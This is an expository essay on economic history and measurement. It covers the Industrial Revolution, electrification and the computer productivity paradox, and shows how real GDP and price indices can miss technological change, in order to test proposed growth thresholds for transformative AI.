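- GDP per person
- the share of people in extreme poverty
- the energy people capture each day as food, fuel and raw materials
- war-making capacity, as a stand-in for technological power
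- the share of people living in a democracy.

All six measures improve sharply soon after 1800. Average life expectancy had probably changed by about five years in all of earlier history, and then rose by about 36. World GDP per person, in 1990 dollars, was between roughly $90 and $200 until 1800. It reached $300 in 1850 and $6,539 in 2000.

That last rise is nearly 22-fold, but it took average growth of only 2.1 per cent a year. It looks almost vertical because 150 years occupy a twentieth of the width of a chart that covers 3,000. The vertical scale also makes the line before 1800 look flat, because the axis runs past 6,000 dollars, even though GDP per person at times differed by a factor of two. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone plot GDP and war-making capacity on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances mean equal ratios, and the bend is still there. So the break is real, but a reader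 can't tell from a chart covering 3,000 years whether it took ten years or a hundred.

Part of the flatness is also an assumption, because nobody has the early data on life expectancy and poverty, and Muehlhauser drew those lines to match what historians generally believe. His figures for energy and war-making cover only the most developed regions of East and West, and he found no usable long-run measure of happiness or social life. He dates the bend to about 1800–1880 and notes that the very large gains took many more decades. He also thinks it quite plausible that the Industrial Revolution was not the main cause of those gains.

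### Wages, weavers and heights

People who lived through the early decades saw little of this. According to Crafts, output per worker in Britain rose by 25 per cent between 1770 and 1830, and real earnings rose by 14 per cent. By 1860 output per worker was 64 per cent above its 1770 level, and real earnings were 55 per cent above theirs. The economist Robert Allen called the lag in wages "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who blamed industrialists for growing rich at workers' expense.

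Some workers fared much worse than the averages suggest. Machine spinning at first made yarn plentiful, which raised handloom weavers' weekly pay from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 in 1805. Then the power loom spread, and by 1830 their pay was back at 75 pence. The number of handloom weavers fell from 240,000 in 1820 to 43,000 in 1850.

Historians still disagree about how much average real earnings rose in Britain between 1780 and 1840. Estimates include 12, 18, 35 and 46.5 per cent. They differ because researchers choose different pay records and cost-of-living indices.

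They also disagree about what to compare the outcome with. Population growth had tripled, to more than 1 per cent a year, and Crafts estimates that if the economy had responded as it did in earlier times, the extra people would have cut real wages by about a quarter by 1820. By that comparison, even a small rise in wages was a considerable achievement. The University of Leeds' *Was the Industrial Revolution Really Bad?* describes historians who go further and blame workers' poverty on the preceding thousands of years without industry.

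Adult height can serve as a check that doesn't rely on prices, because hunger and illness in childhood stunt growth. Army records suggest that British men born around 1850 were shorter than those born in the 1820s, though the men who enlisted may not have been typical. Muehlhauser considered height for his charts but could not estimate a world average he trusted.

### Electricity and the rebuilt factory

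The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation of why a major technology can take so long to raise productivity. His example was the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity.

A steam-powered factory typically had one large engine that drove all the machines through shafts and belts. The machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, often on several floors. When owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the engine with a single motor and kept the shafts. This saved some fuel but left the work much as it was. The large gain came from giving each machine its own motor, because owners could then spread the factory over a single floor, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest. But this required a new building, and few owners would abandon a sound old one.

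Crafts (2002) notes in *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* that excitement about electricity began in the 1880s but the main gain in productivity came in the 1920s. That delay of about 40 years is roughly half the one he gives for steam.

Later figures complicate David's account. US TFP growth rose from 0.4 per cent a year in 1855–1890 to 1.3 per cent in 1890–1905, then to 1.5 per cent in 1905–1927. Most of that acceleration came before the factory redesign of the 1920s, so something else must explain much of it. Researchers have since cut the interwar estimate from about 2.2 to 1.8 per cent by accounting more fully for workforce quality. In Britain, which could buy the same motors, growth was only 0.4 per cent in 1899–1913 and 0.9 per cent in 1924–1937, on Crafts's figures. David's mechanism is convincing for factories, but it doesn't give forecasters a standard lag to apply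 to the next technology. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) compares steam, electricity and computing, and finds that computing's contribution was already relatively large before 1995.

US TFP growth more than tripled between 1855–1890 and 1890–1905, so the early electrical age meets the lower end of the threshold that Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose. Muehlhauser regards a change of that size as too small to be transformative. Growth since the Second World War has raised the baseline, so to pass the same test today, AI would have to raise US TFP growth to at least 3 per cent a year. That is more than double the highest rate in the table for industrialising Britain.

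### A century or a year

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) identifies the choice of time frame as one of three questions that divide people who expect AI to transform society from sceptics. Whether past growth counts as transformative can depend on that choice. If the test is whether output per person becomes ten times higher within 150 years, the world after 1850 passes easily. If the test is whether output grows by 10 per cent in any one year, average growth of 2 per cent gives no reason to expect a pass, and an official checking British growth in 1830 would have found nothing unusual.

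Karnofsky's phrase "comparable to" covers both tests. Someone who expects the effects of AI to build up over a century can cite the Industrial Revolution as accurately as someone who expects 30 per cent growth, but the second person needs a further reason to think AI will work faster than steam did. There are respectable reasons to think so. Crafts points out that the age of steam had no equivalent of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip, and software can spread without the new boilers that steam required. These are claims about AI, so a growth threshold that depends on them has to be defended by arguing for them, not just by citing the Industrial Revolution.

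## The dispute over whether computers transformed the economy

Economists began arguing about computers' effect on growth while offices were still installing them, though they had measured the effects of steam and electricity long afterwards. In July 1987 Robert Solow, an MIT economist who won the Nobel prize that year for his work on growth, reviewed a book on American manufacturing by Stephen Cohen and John Zysman. Cohen and Zysman believed that programmable automation had revolutionised factories, but wrote that they didn't need to show a break in productivity growth, since any break would depend on how effectively firms used the technology.

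Solow's *We'd Better Watch Out* (1987) calls this a cop-out. He points out that productivity growth had slowed everywhere, even in Japan, during what everyone felt was a technological revolution: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." In the review, Solow was complaining about authors who announced a revolution and excused themselves from showing its effects, though people now quote the line as a puzzle about computers, the Solow paradox.

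Chad Syverson's *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown* (2016) divides the post-war record into four periods. The last column shows how long output per hour would take to double at each period's growth rate.

| Period | Growth in US output per hour, per year | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1947–1973 | 2.7% | 26 |
| 1974–1994 | 1.6% | 44 |
| 1995–2004 | 2.8% | 25 |
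| 2005–2015 | 1.3% | 54 |

Economists have argued about what role computers played when growth fell in the 1970s as computers spread, when it recovered in the mid-1990s, and when it fell again after 2004.

### Early explanations of the paradox

*The Solow Productivity Paradox* (Triplett, 1998) reviews seven explanations for the paradox. The simplest is that computers were a small part of the economy in money terms. As with early steam engines, their small share of national income limited how much they could add to growth. In the early 1990s American businesses increased their stock of computer hardware by about 17.5 per cent a year, but hardware earned only 1.4 per cent of business income, so it added about a quarter of a percentage point to annual growth. Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, two Federal Reserve economists, had concluded from a similar calculation in 1994 that expectations had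 been unrealistic and there was no puzzle to explain.

Nobody can observe the income share directly. *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (Oliner and Sichel, 2000) estimates it by assuming that firms invest until every kind of capital earns the same net return. Personal computers lost value quickly, so they had to earn enough to cover that loss as well as the net return. For 1997 the paper adds a net return of about 4 per cent, depreciation of about 30 per cent and a price fall of 34 per cent, so each dollar's worth of computers had to earn 68 cents a year. The assumption affects most of the estimates in this dispute. If firms wasted money on computers, the method would still attribute a normal return to the machines, and the waste would appear as lower TFP growth.

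A more hopeful explanation was that the gains from computers were delayed. In 1990, Paul David used his history of the electric factory to predict that computers would also raise productivity once firms had reorganised around them. Triplett doubts that electricity is a useful guide, and cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr's warning that analogies about technology are especially dangerous. But David had at least described a mechanism and made a testable prediction.

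Other economists blamed the statistics. Zvi Griliches noted that more than 70 per cent of private computer investment went into trade, finance and other services, where statisticians struggle to measure output or even define it. For example, a cash machine withdrawal costs a bank about half as much as one from a teller, but customers make about twice as many withdrawals, so the bank saves little. Most of the gain is convenience, which the output figures omit because customers usually get it free.

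Triplett accepts that such errors probably hid some of what computers contributed, but he doubts that they caused the slowdown. Statisticians had missed benefits before 1973 too, and the slowdown was abrupt, so their errors could have made steady growth look like a slowdown only if they had suddenly become much larger. He found little evidence that they had.

Another explanation is that people could see more new products every year even as the growth rate stayed the same or fell. An economy that has doubled in size needs about twice as many comparable innovations a year to keep growing at the same rate.

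### The revival of the late 1990s

Growth in output per hour rose from 1.6 per cent a year in 1991–95 to 2.7 per cent in 1996–99, and Oliner and Sichel broke the increase down by source.

| Source of the faster growth | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|
| More information technology per hour worked | 0.46 |
| Greater efficiency in making computers and the chips inside them | 0.26 |
| Greater efficiency in making other chips | 0.11 |
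| TFP growth in the rest of business | 0.32 |
| More of other kinds of capital per hour worked | 0.04 |
| Changes in the quality of the workforce | −0.13 |
| Total (after rounding) | 1.05 |

The first two rows account for about two-thirds of the total. Oliner and Sichel used prices to estimate efficiency in chipmaking. If chip prices fall much faster than the cost of making chips would at constant efficiency, chipmakers must be getting more output from their inputs, or they would go out of business.

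In *Raising the Speed Limit*, Jorgenson and Stiroh (2000) used a broader measure of output and found that TFP growth rose from 0.34 per cent a year in 1973–95 to 0.99 per cent in 1995–98, with much of the gain coming from the industries that made the technology. Computer prices fell by 15 per cent a year in the early 1990s and then by 28 per cent a year, so firms bought many more machines. The extra machines raised output per hour, but Jorgenson and Stiroh saw little sign that they also raised TFP in the industries that used them. They noted that finance and other services, which used the technology most intensively, had relatively slow productivity growth, but conceded that poor measurement of services may be part of the reason.

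### Gordon's case against the computer

Robert Gordon of Northwestern University thought even this evidence overstated the computer's contribution, because part of the productivity gain came from the economic boom and would not last. *Does the 'New Economy' Measure up to the Great Inventions* (Gordon 2000) finds that productivity growth was 1.35 percentage points higher in 1995–99 than in 1972–95. Gordon attributes 0.54 points to the boom and 0.81 to a faster trend. Of the 0.81 points, he attributes about 0.2 to changes in price measurement and in the workforce, and the rest to computers.

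Gordon then removed the manufacturers of durable goods, which include the makers of computers and telecommunications equipment. In the remaining 88 per cent of the private economy, the trend rose by only 0.24 points, and by 0.05 after his adjustments for prices and the workforce. Firms there had bought most of the country's computers, and those computers alone should have raised output per hour by more than that, so TFP growth there must have slowed. He concluded that Solow's paradox still held for most of the economy.

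Robert Gordon argued that computing power had become cheap much faster than people could find good uses for it. A faster machine doesn't give a person more hours in the day or make a letter much quicker to type. Firms had adopted the most valuable uses early, so he placed the computer's greatest benefits a decade or more in the past, whereas Paul David had predicted that they were still to come. Gordon thought much internet activity replaced things people already did, such as ordering from catalogues. Much internet investment also went into competing for existing customers, as when established booksellers built websites to defend themselves against Amazon.

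Gordon gave precise figures for the split between trend and boom, but they are uncertain because he had to estimate the trend while the boom was still under way. If the economy could have sustained unemployment of 4.5 per cent, instead of the 5 per cent he assumed, another 0.11 points would count as trend. Oliner and Sichel declined to attempt such a split for this reason. They also noted that an earlier version of Gordon's argument, which credited the whole trend improvement to computer manufacturing, no longer held after the national accounts were revised. *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival*, a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, describes an emerging consensus that both making and using the technology had contributed substantially.

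Over the next few years, technology shares collapsed, firms cut their spending on computers, and the economy went into recession in 2001, yet productivity growth rose further. This counts against Gordon's view that much of the revival depended on the boom. Oliner, Sichel and Stiroh (2007), in *Explaining a Productive Decade*, attribute the later strength mostly to faster TFP growth outside the industries that produced the technology. That might have been David's delayed gain, but they found no link after 2000 between an industry's investment in information technology and its change in productivity growth. Industries whose profits had fallen furthest tended to improve the most, which suggests that some of the gain came from cost-cutting.

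Oliner and colleagues forecast productivity growth of 2.25 per cent a year, with a range from 1.25 to 3.25. Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh expected about 2.5 per cent a year for a decade. Productivity grew by 1.3 per cent a year in 2005–2015, near the bottom of Oliner and colleagues' range. Gordon probably underestimated the revival while it lasted, but he was right to doubt that it would continue. Frey describes the revival as the only burst of US productivity growth since the early 1970s.

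### Running water or everything since 2002

In 2012 Gordon illustrated his argument with a choice between two options. The first is to keep running water, indoor toilets and the technology of 2002, including a laptop and Amazon, but nothing invented since. The second is to have everything invented up to 2012, including Facebook and the iPad, but to carry water into the house and use an outdoor toilet. Gordon's audiences found the choice obvious and picked the first option.

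The choice is good evidence against the view that a decade of new gadgets must have improved life as much as the great inventions did. It tests value to the user, so it avoids most of the difficulties with price indices and uncertain trends.

But it compares a water system that cities spent generations building with only ten years of inventions, not with computers as a whole. The first option keeps personal computers, email, search engines and online shopping, along with the computers that run banks, airlines and hospitals. A fairer comparison would set running water against all computing since the 1940s, or ten years of digital inventions against ten years of improvements in plumbing. Many people would still keep the water, but they would probably have to think about it once they realised that their wages, medical records and food deliveries depended on computing.

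The choice also relies on consumer surplus, the value people get from something beyond what they pay for it, which Gordon's productivity figures leave out. The answer seems so easy because running water gives households an enormous surplus. If that surplus counts in favour of running water, it has to count in favour of search engines too.

### Syverson's tests of the mismeasurement hypothesis

After measured productivity growth slowed again in 2004, some economists suspected that actual growth had not slowed. People were spending hours a day on smartphones and social networks that cost them little or nothing and so added little to GDP. Syverson calls this the mismeasurement hypothesis. He considers it plausible, and began by calculating how much output GDP would have to be missing for it to explain the slowdown.

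Syverson estimates that if productivity had kept growing at its 1995–2004 rate, US output in 2015 would have been 15 per cent higher, a difference of $2.7 trillion, or $8,400 a person. He chose this figure to be cautious, because applying the slowdown in private business to the whole economy gives $3.2 trillion. He later put the missing output at about $3 trillion, or $9,200 a person, and then at $4 trillion in an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Syverson on Productivity* (2018). The sum keeps rising because the gap compounds while the slowdown lasts. He tested the hypothesis in four ways.

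If uncounted digital benefits caused the slowdown, measured productivity growth should have fallen more in countries that use more digital technology. Productivity growth fell in 29 of the 30 countries he examined, from an average of 2.6 per cent a year to 1.4 per cent. The size of the fall had no visible relationship to the share of households with broadband, or to information technology's share of the economy once he removed Ireland, an outlier. However, the broadband comparison covers only 25 countries and has a wide margin of error. It is compatible with a country slowing by an extra 0.7 percentage points, more than half of the average slowdown, if 40 per cent more of its households had broadband.

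People need an internet connection to use most free digital services, so what they would pay for the connection should reflect what the services are worth to them. Syverson updated several estimates of this value to 2015. Most came to less than 5 per cent of the missing output. The largest, based on valuing the hours people spend online at their hourly wage, was $842 billion, less than a third of it.

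The industries that make and service digital technology produced 7.7 per cent of GDP in 2004, and their real output grew by about $545 billion over the next 11 years. To account for the missing $2.7 trillion as well, their output per worker would have had to rise by 363 per cent. Manufacturers of durable goods, who led the earlier revival, raised theirs by 83 per cent in 1995–2004. Some of the benefit might have gone to firms that use digital products, so Syverson repeated the calculation with total revenues, which include sales to other firms. The unmeasured gain would still have to be four times the measured one. Of the four results, this is the strongest evidence against the hypothesis, because it depends least on how anyone values leisure.

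When a firm pays staff to make something it gives away, the wages count as national income but the product adds nothing to measured spending. Total income should then exceed total measured output, and wages should account for the difference. Income did exceed output after 2004, by an average of 0.4 per cent of GDP. But the gap had opened in 1998, when productivity was growing fast, and the share of income going to employees fell by 2.2 percentage points between 2004 and 2014. These figures are weaker evidence against large unmeasured gains from free services than they seem. Advertisers pay for most free services and recover the cost in the prices of their own products, so these services would not create a gap between income and output even if they were worth trillions.

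Syverson doesn't regard any one of these results as decisive, but he thinks that together they make it more likely than not that much of the slowdown was real. The arithmetic of the third result supports him. Like Triplett before him, he stresses that an omission from GDP can explain a slowdown only if the omission grew suddenly, in this case around 2004.

### Intangible investment and free goods

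Erik Brynjolfsson, the Stanford economist whose TFP threshold appears earlier, has long been the best-known defender of the computer's importance. His most persuasive reply is that, apart from software, the national accounts leave out almost all the intangible investment that accompanies computers. When a firm installs a new computer system, it also retrains staff, redesigns jobs and rewrites procedures, and these changes can be worth more than the machines.

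Suppose a company with 100 employees moves ten of them from serving customers to redesigning how the company works. Its sales fall by 10 per cent while its hours stay the same, so its measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, even though the ten people are making something of lasting value. When they return to serving customers, the company produces more than before. Its measured productivity is then too high, because the statistics don't count the redesign as an input. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson later called this pattern the productivity J-curve, after its shape on a graph. Syverson had earlier been a leading critic of a different claim about mismeasurement.

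The argument strengthens David's account of the delay by explaining why productivity can look worst when firms are investing most in change. But counting intangible investment doesn't always make growth look better. When Oliner and colleagues added estimates of it to their accounts, growth looked better than in the official figures for 1995–2000 but worse after 2000. They also found that intangible investment had been sluggish since 2000, a poor sign for the years that followed.

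Delay is only one way to reconcile exciting technology with slow growth. *Why Is Productivity Growth Slow?* (Syverson 2018) lists three others: the hopes are false, the statistics are wrong, or a few people capture the real benefits while others waste effort competing for a share. Gordon's booksellers would fit the last explanation.

The other reply concerns free goods. Brynjolfsson and JooHee Oh valued the annual gain from new free internet services at more than $100 billion, or about $320 a person. Some later surveys, which ask people how much they would accept to give up such services, imply much larger values. In *Does the Conventional Wisdom About Productivity Need To Be Reconsidered?*, the Harvard economist Martin Feldstein goes further, arguing that the official average growth rate of 2 per cent a year over the previous sixty years may be a substantial underestimate.

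If he is right, living standards have risen more than people think. But this would not show that computers did better than earlier inventions, or that growth didn't slow after 2004, because an error of constant size lowers measured growth equally in every period. Statisticians also missed a great deal in earlier periods. Triplett notes that cars did not enter the US government's price statistics until the 1920s and 1930s, after their quality-adjusted prices had fallen steeply for years. Anyone who adds the unpriced benefits of the smartphone to recent growth would also have to add those of the early car, the electric light and the indoor toilet to growth in their time, and that comparison would suit Gordon's argument.

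### Which disagreements remain

Many of these economists were answering different questions. David agreed with the pessimists that computers had done little for productivity by 1990, but disagreed about when they would. Oliner and Sichel explained the whole increase in productivity growth in the late 1990s, while Gordon asked how much of it would last and how far it had spread beyond a few factories. Syverson asked whether uncounted benefits had grown enough since 2004 to account for $2.7 trillion of missing output, not how much the internet is worth to people in total.

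They also had different parts of life in mind. Output per hour describes what happens in businesses. A grandmother who video-calls her family abroad every evening has gained something from computers, but that gain would not appear in any firm's output per hour, even if statisticians measured it perfectly.

One can consistently believe that computers added a moderate amount to growth for several decades, that the fastest gains ended around 2004, and that computers changed how people communicate more than anything since the telephone. Economists still disagree about the size of the benefits nobody pays for and about whether productivity will surge again, a question on which Brynjolfsson and Gordon eventually made a bet. Syverson notes that electricity and the internal combustion engine raised productivity in several waves, so one slow decade doesn't rule out a second wave from computing.

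### Computing against the thresholds

Oliner and Sichel's figures also allow a rough estimate of the total effect. Between 1974 and 1999, growing use of information technology and more efficient production of computers and chips together added about 0.8 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour. Over 26 years this made output per hour about 23 per cent higher. The true effect could be smaller, because firms without computers would have bought other equipment, or larger, because the estimate leaves out any improvements computers prompted in how other industries worked.

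The table compares the best four years of the revival, 1996–99, with the thresholds for transformative AI. Several of the thresholds apply to the whole world, so using only the country that led in computing makes the comparison favorable to computers.

| Threshold | US business in 1996–99 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| TFP growth of 3 to 5 times the post-war average, or at least 3% a year (Brynjolfsson and colleagues) | 1.25% a year | No |
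| Growth above 10% a year (Mann) | 4.9% a year | No |
| Output doubles in four years (Christiano) | On course to double in 14 years | No |
| Growth of 30% a year (Cotra) | 4.9% a year | No |

Computing fails all four thresholds, most by a wide margin. Only the TFP threshold is arguable, because "historical average" could refer to more than one period. TFP growth of 1.25 per cent was 3.1 times the average for 1974–90, so someone using that baseline in 1999 could say computers had met the threshold. On Jorgenson and Stiroh's figures, TFP growth was 2.9 times the average for 1973–95, just short of the threshold. Both baselines cover the slump that made Solow's remark famous. Triplett gives an average of 1.9 per cent for 1948–73, and TFP growth in the revival was still slow by that standard.

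The revival also shows why output growth is a poor substitute for TFP growth. Tripling US TFP growth would imply output growth of about 5 per cent a year, and business output grew by 4.9 per cent a year in these four years. But 1.5 percentage points of this came from people working more hours and 1.8 from additional capital. A forecaster who used 5 per cent output growth as a stand-in for the TFP threshold would have nearly classified the late 1990s as transformative.

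Many people did call computers transformative. Gordon quotes the economist Kenneth Flamm, who judged the revolution that began with the transistor arguably more impressive than the Industrial Revolution. There is a good case that computing meets at least one published definition, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's middle level, which requires practically irreversible change in most important aspects of life, because hospitals, banks and power grids could not easily go back to working without computers. It would not reach their highest level, which requires a change in human progress on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

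An AI boom that repeated the growth rates of the late 1990s for thirty years would not meet any of the four growth thresholds in the table. Anyone who thinks computers transformed the economy can therefore either accept those thresholds and stop calling the computer transformative, or keep calling it transformative and judge AI by a lower threshold.

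## Real GDP and why it can miss a technological upheaval

Three of the four growth thresholds that computing fails to meet are rates of real GDP growth, and economists calculate the fourth, TFP growth, from the same figures. Whether AI meets these thresholds will therefore depend on how statisticians add up output when some goods have become much cheaper and others did not exist ten years earlier.

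### Apples, brass and chain-weighting

Under chain-weighting, real growth in any one period is a weighted average:

*g* = σ₁*g*₁ + σ₂*g*₂ + … + σₙ*g*ₙ

Here *g*₁ is the growth in the quantity of good 1 and σ₁ is its share of spending. If restaurant meals account for 5 per cent of spending, a 10 per cent rise in the number of meals adds half a percentage point to real growth. The word "chain" refers to linking the growth rates of successive periods.

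The choice of weights matters most when prices are changing fast. Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, imagines an economy that produces only apples and brass. In the first year people buy three units of each, at a dollar a unit. Then a better way to make brass cuts its price to ten cents, and people buy 15 units of brass and still three of apples. Output has tripled at the old prices, from $6 to $18, but has risen by only 36 per cent at the new prices, from $3.30 to $4.50.

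The US Bureau of Economic Analysis combines the two answers by multiplying the two ratios and taking the square root, which in this case gives growth of 102 per cent. Suppose brass-making improves by the same amount in each of the next two years, so that production quintuples and the price falls by nine-tenths each year.

| Year of improvement | Brass's share of spending beforehand | Growth in brass | Growth in real GDP |
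|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 400% | 102% |
| Second | 33% | 400% | 67% |
| Third | 20% | 400% | 41% |

Brass production grows equally fast in all three years, but it adds less to GDP growth each year because people spend a shrinking share of their income on it. Over the whole period, chain-weighted GDP rises 4.7-fold. GDP would have risen 63-fold if measured at the original prices, and 12 per cent at the final prices.

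Wentworth concludes that real GDP mostly tracks goods that technology has not revolutionised. He thinks this is why US real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960, although he guesses that his laptop or smartphone would have cost at least a hundred times an average person's annual income then, if anyone could have made one. His argument is strongest for statistics that value all years at recent prices. The US has used chain-weighting instead since 1996, as he acknowledges, but he tried that method and thinks the lesson is much the same. The table partly supports him. A revolution in one industry does raise chain-weighted growth, sometimes by a lot, but the effect fades as the product becomes cheap.

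Wentworth argues that real GDP could look smooth even after a sudden jump in AI, because the goods AI had not made cheaper, such as paintings by the old masters, which would be as scarce as ever, would dominate the calculation. He is replying to people who argue that AI's effects will be gradual because real GDP has grown smoothly through several technological revolutions.

Wentworth prefers GDP at old prices as a measure of how strange the future might look to people today, since GDP at 1960 prices shows how strange the present would look to someone from 1960. Philip Trammell, an economist at the research group Epoch AI, disagrees in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025). He imagines that someone finds a very cheap way to make caviar and a car that runs on it. GDP at today's prices might then grow enormously without the world looking strange. Jess Riedel,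 in a comment on Trammell's post, makes the same objection with transistors, which cost about $1,000 each in 1949. The world now makes almost 10²¹ of them a year, so at 1949 prices their output would be worth nearly a trillion trillion dollars. Most of those transistors do jobs that nobody would have paid $1,000 for, so a fall in a good's price is a poor guide to how much the good has changed people's lives.

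### Price indices and the history of light

Statisticians usually estimate real output by dividing spending in dollars by a price index, rather than by counting quantities directly. The index is an average of price changes, weighted by what people spend on each good. If it overstates inflation by one percentage point a year, measured real growth is about one point too low.

Statisticians try to follow the price of the same product over time. When a better model replaces an old one, they have to judge how much of the price difference pays for the improvement. If a new computer costs the same as last year's and does twice as much, the price of computing has halved. AI already raises this problem. Carollo and colleagues report that software prices have risen and suggest that added AI features may be part of the reason. Any part of the increase that pays for added capability is real output, not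 inflation.

Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues, including Syverson, looked for improvements that official figures miss by comparing consumer price indices with producer and import price indices. In industries with rapid technological change, the consumer indices showed less inflation. They estimate that official figures understate TFP growth by 1.7 percentage points in durable goods manufacturing and by 0.4 points in other manufacturing, and they find no such error outside manufacturing. The correction would be large for makers of computers and cars but modest for the whole economy, which consists mostly of services.

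New goods are harder to account for because they have no earlier price. In theory, a new good's price falls from the level at which nobody would buy it to what the first customers pay. Price indices usually leave out this fall. The omission is greatest for goods such as free software, which people can start using in large quantities.

The best-known demonstration of how much a price index can miss is a study of artificial light by William Nordhaus of Yale University. He wanted to price light itself instead of the candles, oil and bulbs people buy to get it. According to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*, he burned 9 kilograms of wood in front of a light meter, and the fire lasted three hours. He then did the same with a Roman lamp he had bought and filled with sesame oil.

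Human Progress gives some of Nordhaus's results in lumens per watt, the amount of light a device produces from a given amount of power. The sesame-oil lamp produced 0.06, a whale-oil lamp 0.13 and an early gas lamp 0.25. Electric filament bulbs produced 2.6 in 1883 and about 14 by 1990, and a compact fluorescent bulb produced 68 in 1992. AIER, an American economic research institute, quotes Nordhaus's calculation that lighting became 900 times as efficient between 1800 and 1992.

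Conventional price indices missed nearly all of the fall in the price of light. Nordhaus (1996), in *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?*, compared his price of light with a traditional index and found that the index had overstated the rise in price by a factor of between 900 and 1,600 since the start of the nineteenth century, or by 3.6 to 3.9 per cent a year over 192 years.

Such an error in the price of a single good barely affects total growth. If people spend 1 per cent of their income on light, correcting its price adds less than 0.04 percentage points a year to real GDP growth. But Nordhaus worries that many other goods may be mismeasured in the same way, in which case the figures greatly understate the growth of real wages and output since the Industrial Revolution. Nordhaus (1998), in *Quality Change in Price Indexes*, calls the remaining uncertainties about quality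 "massive".

A widespread error would also change the thresholds. Cotra's figure of 30 per cent is ten times present world growth. If true growth were 5 per cent a year instead of 3, the same multiple would put the threshold at 50 per cent. Better price indices might therefore raise both past and future growth figures without bringing AI any closer to a threshold defined as a multiple of past growth.

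### Gaps that better data could close

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, treats the quality and new goods that GDP misses as "merely measurement issues". Other familiar complaints about GDP belong in the same group. GDP counts cooking done by a restaurant but not by a family. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) repeats the economists' old example of a man who marries his maid. GDP falls because he no longer pays her, though she does the same work. GDP also leaves out good health and pleasant weather, which make life better without anyone buying them. A customer with enough bargaining power can pay less for a good than it is worth to her, so spending gives that good too little weight.

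AI could widen these gaps. If a family stops paying an accountant $300 to prepare its tax return and uses a free chatbot instead, spending falls by $300 even though the family gets the same service.

In principle, researchers can fill all these gaps with more information. They can estimate the value of housework, or ask people how much money they would accept to give up a free product, as the GDP-B project does. Trammell's deeper objection would remain even if they did this perfectly.

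For real GDP to be a consistent measure of prosperity, everyone must have the same tastes, and those tastes must be homothetic, meaning that people divide their spending in the same proportions however rich they become. If both conditions hold, growth in real consumption exactly matches growth in an index of how well off people are. But people's tastes are not homothetic, because starving people spend most of their money on food and billionaires spend hardly any of theirs on it.

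This matters because changes in income then alter the weights in the growth formula. Suppose people spend a larger share of their income on music once they have plenty of food. Growth in music then gets more weight if it comes after growth in food than if it comes before. The economy ends up with the same amount of food and music either way, but statisticians report different total growth. Economists call such a measure path-dependent.

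Trammell's example is an economy that at first produces only food, with output growing 5 per cent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by only 1 per cent a year. People can get only so much satisfaction from food, so they gradually shift their spending to music, and real GDP growth falls from 5 per cent towards 1 per cent. Trammell and Jones (2026) point out in *When GDP Misleads* that GDP would eventually be far higher if nobody had invented the quartet, even though the invention makes people better off.

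Real GDP behaves most oddly if people lose the quartets again. Suppose music takes up nearly all spending for 30 years, so real GDP grows by about 35 per cent. In an economy that never had music, it would have grown by 332 per cent. Once the quartets are gone, both economies have exactly the same food and nothing else. But real GDP in the economy that once had music was already less than a third of real GDP in the other, and losing the quartets reduces it further. No survey or price index can correct this discrepancy, because every price and quantity in the example is already accurate.

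Trammell gives two reasons why the arrival of many new goods might slow measured growth. First, a fixed number of researchers must divide their attention among more products. If they could raise productivity by 5 per cent a year for one good, they might manage only 2.5 per cent for each of two. Second, producers often learn by doing, and they may need time to gain enough experience with a new good for its output to grow quickly. Some new goods do grow quickly, however. Computer chips are newer than violin concerts, and their production has grown far faster.

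### Growth of 2, 30 and then 1.5 per cent

In his 2025 post, Trammell describes an economy in which automation is complete, production accelerates enormously and GDP growth still ends up lower than it began. There are two goods, and everyone's satisfaction is:

*U* = ln *x*₁ + *x*₂

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the amounts of good 1 and good 2 that a person consumes. Each extra unit of good 2 adds one unit of satisfaction. An extra unit of good 1 adds 1/*x*₁, so it adds less the more of good 1 the person already has.

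| Period | What happens to production | Real GDP growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Before year 0 | Only good 1 exists, and its production grows by 2% a year | 2% |
| Years 0 to 14 | A breakthrough automates good 1 and makes good 2 possible; productivity grows by 30% a year for both | 30% |
| After year 14 | Productivity grows by 100% a year for good 1 and stops growing for good 2 | 1.5% |

When the breakthrough comes, people are consuming one unit of good 1. Another unit would be worth as much to them as a unit of good 2, and the two cost the same. Any more of good 1 would be worth less, so the economy puts all its new capacity into good 2. Growth of 30 per cent a year, compounded continuously, multiplies capacity by about 67 in 14 years. People then have one unit of good 1 and 66 units of good 2. The prices are still equal, so good 1 accounts for 1/67 of spending.

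That share never changes afterwards. Each time production of good 1 doubles, its price halves, but so does the value of an extra unit. People therefore have no reason to spend more or less of their income on it, and they keep buying 66 units of good 2. Real GDP growth is the weighted average of the two:

(1/67 × 100%) + (66/67 × 0%) = 1.5%

If nobody had been able to make good 2, growth would have gone from 2 to 30 to 100 per cent. But people would have been much worse off. By year 14 they would have had 67 units of good 1, which gives a satisfaction of 4.2, compared with 66 in the economy with both goods. From then on satisfaction rises at the same pace in both economies, so the gap never closes. If production of good 1 doubles every year, ten years later real GDP is nearly 900 times as high in the economy that is worse off.

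The example is a little less damaging to growth thresholds than the final figure suggests. This economy grew by 30 per cent a year for 14 years, so anyone watching would have seen it reach Cotra's number. Only someone who started measuring in year 15 would think that growth had slowed since before the breakthrough. The result also depends on the satisfaction formula. With a logarithm, GDP growth is a constant fraction of growth in good 1, so it would still accelerate if growth in good 1 did. If satisfaction from good 1 had an upper limit, GDP growth would fall towards zero instead. Trammell guesses that the goods available today have such a limit, and that new goods have already raised people above earlier limits many times.

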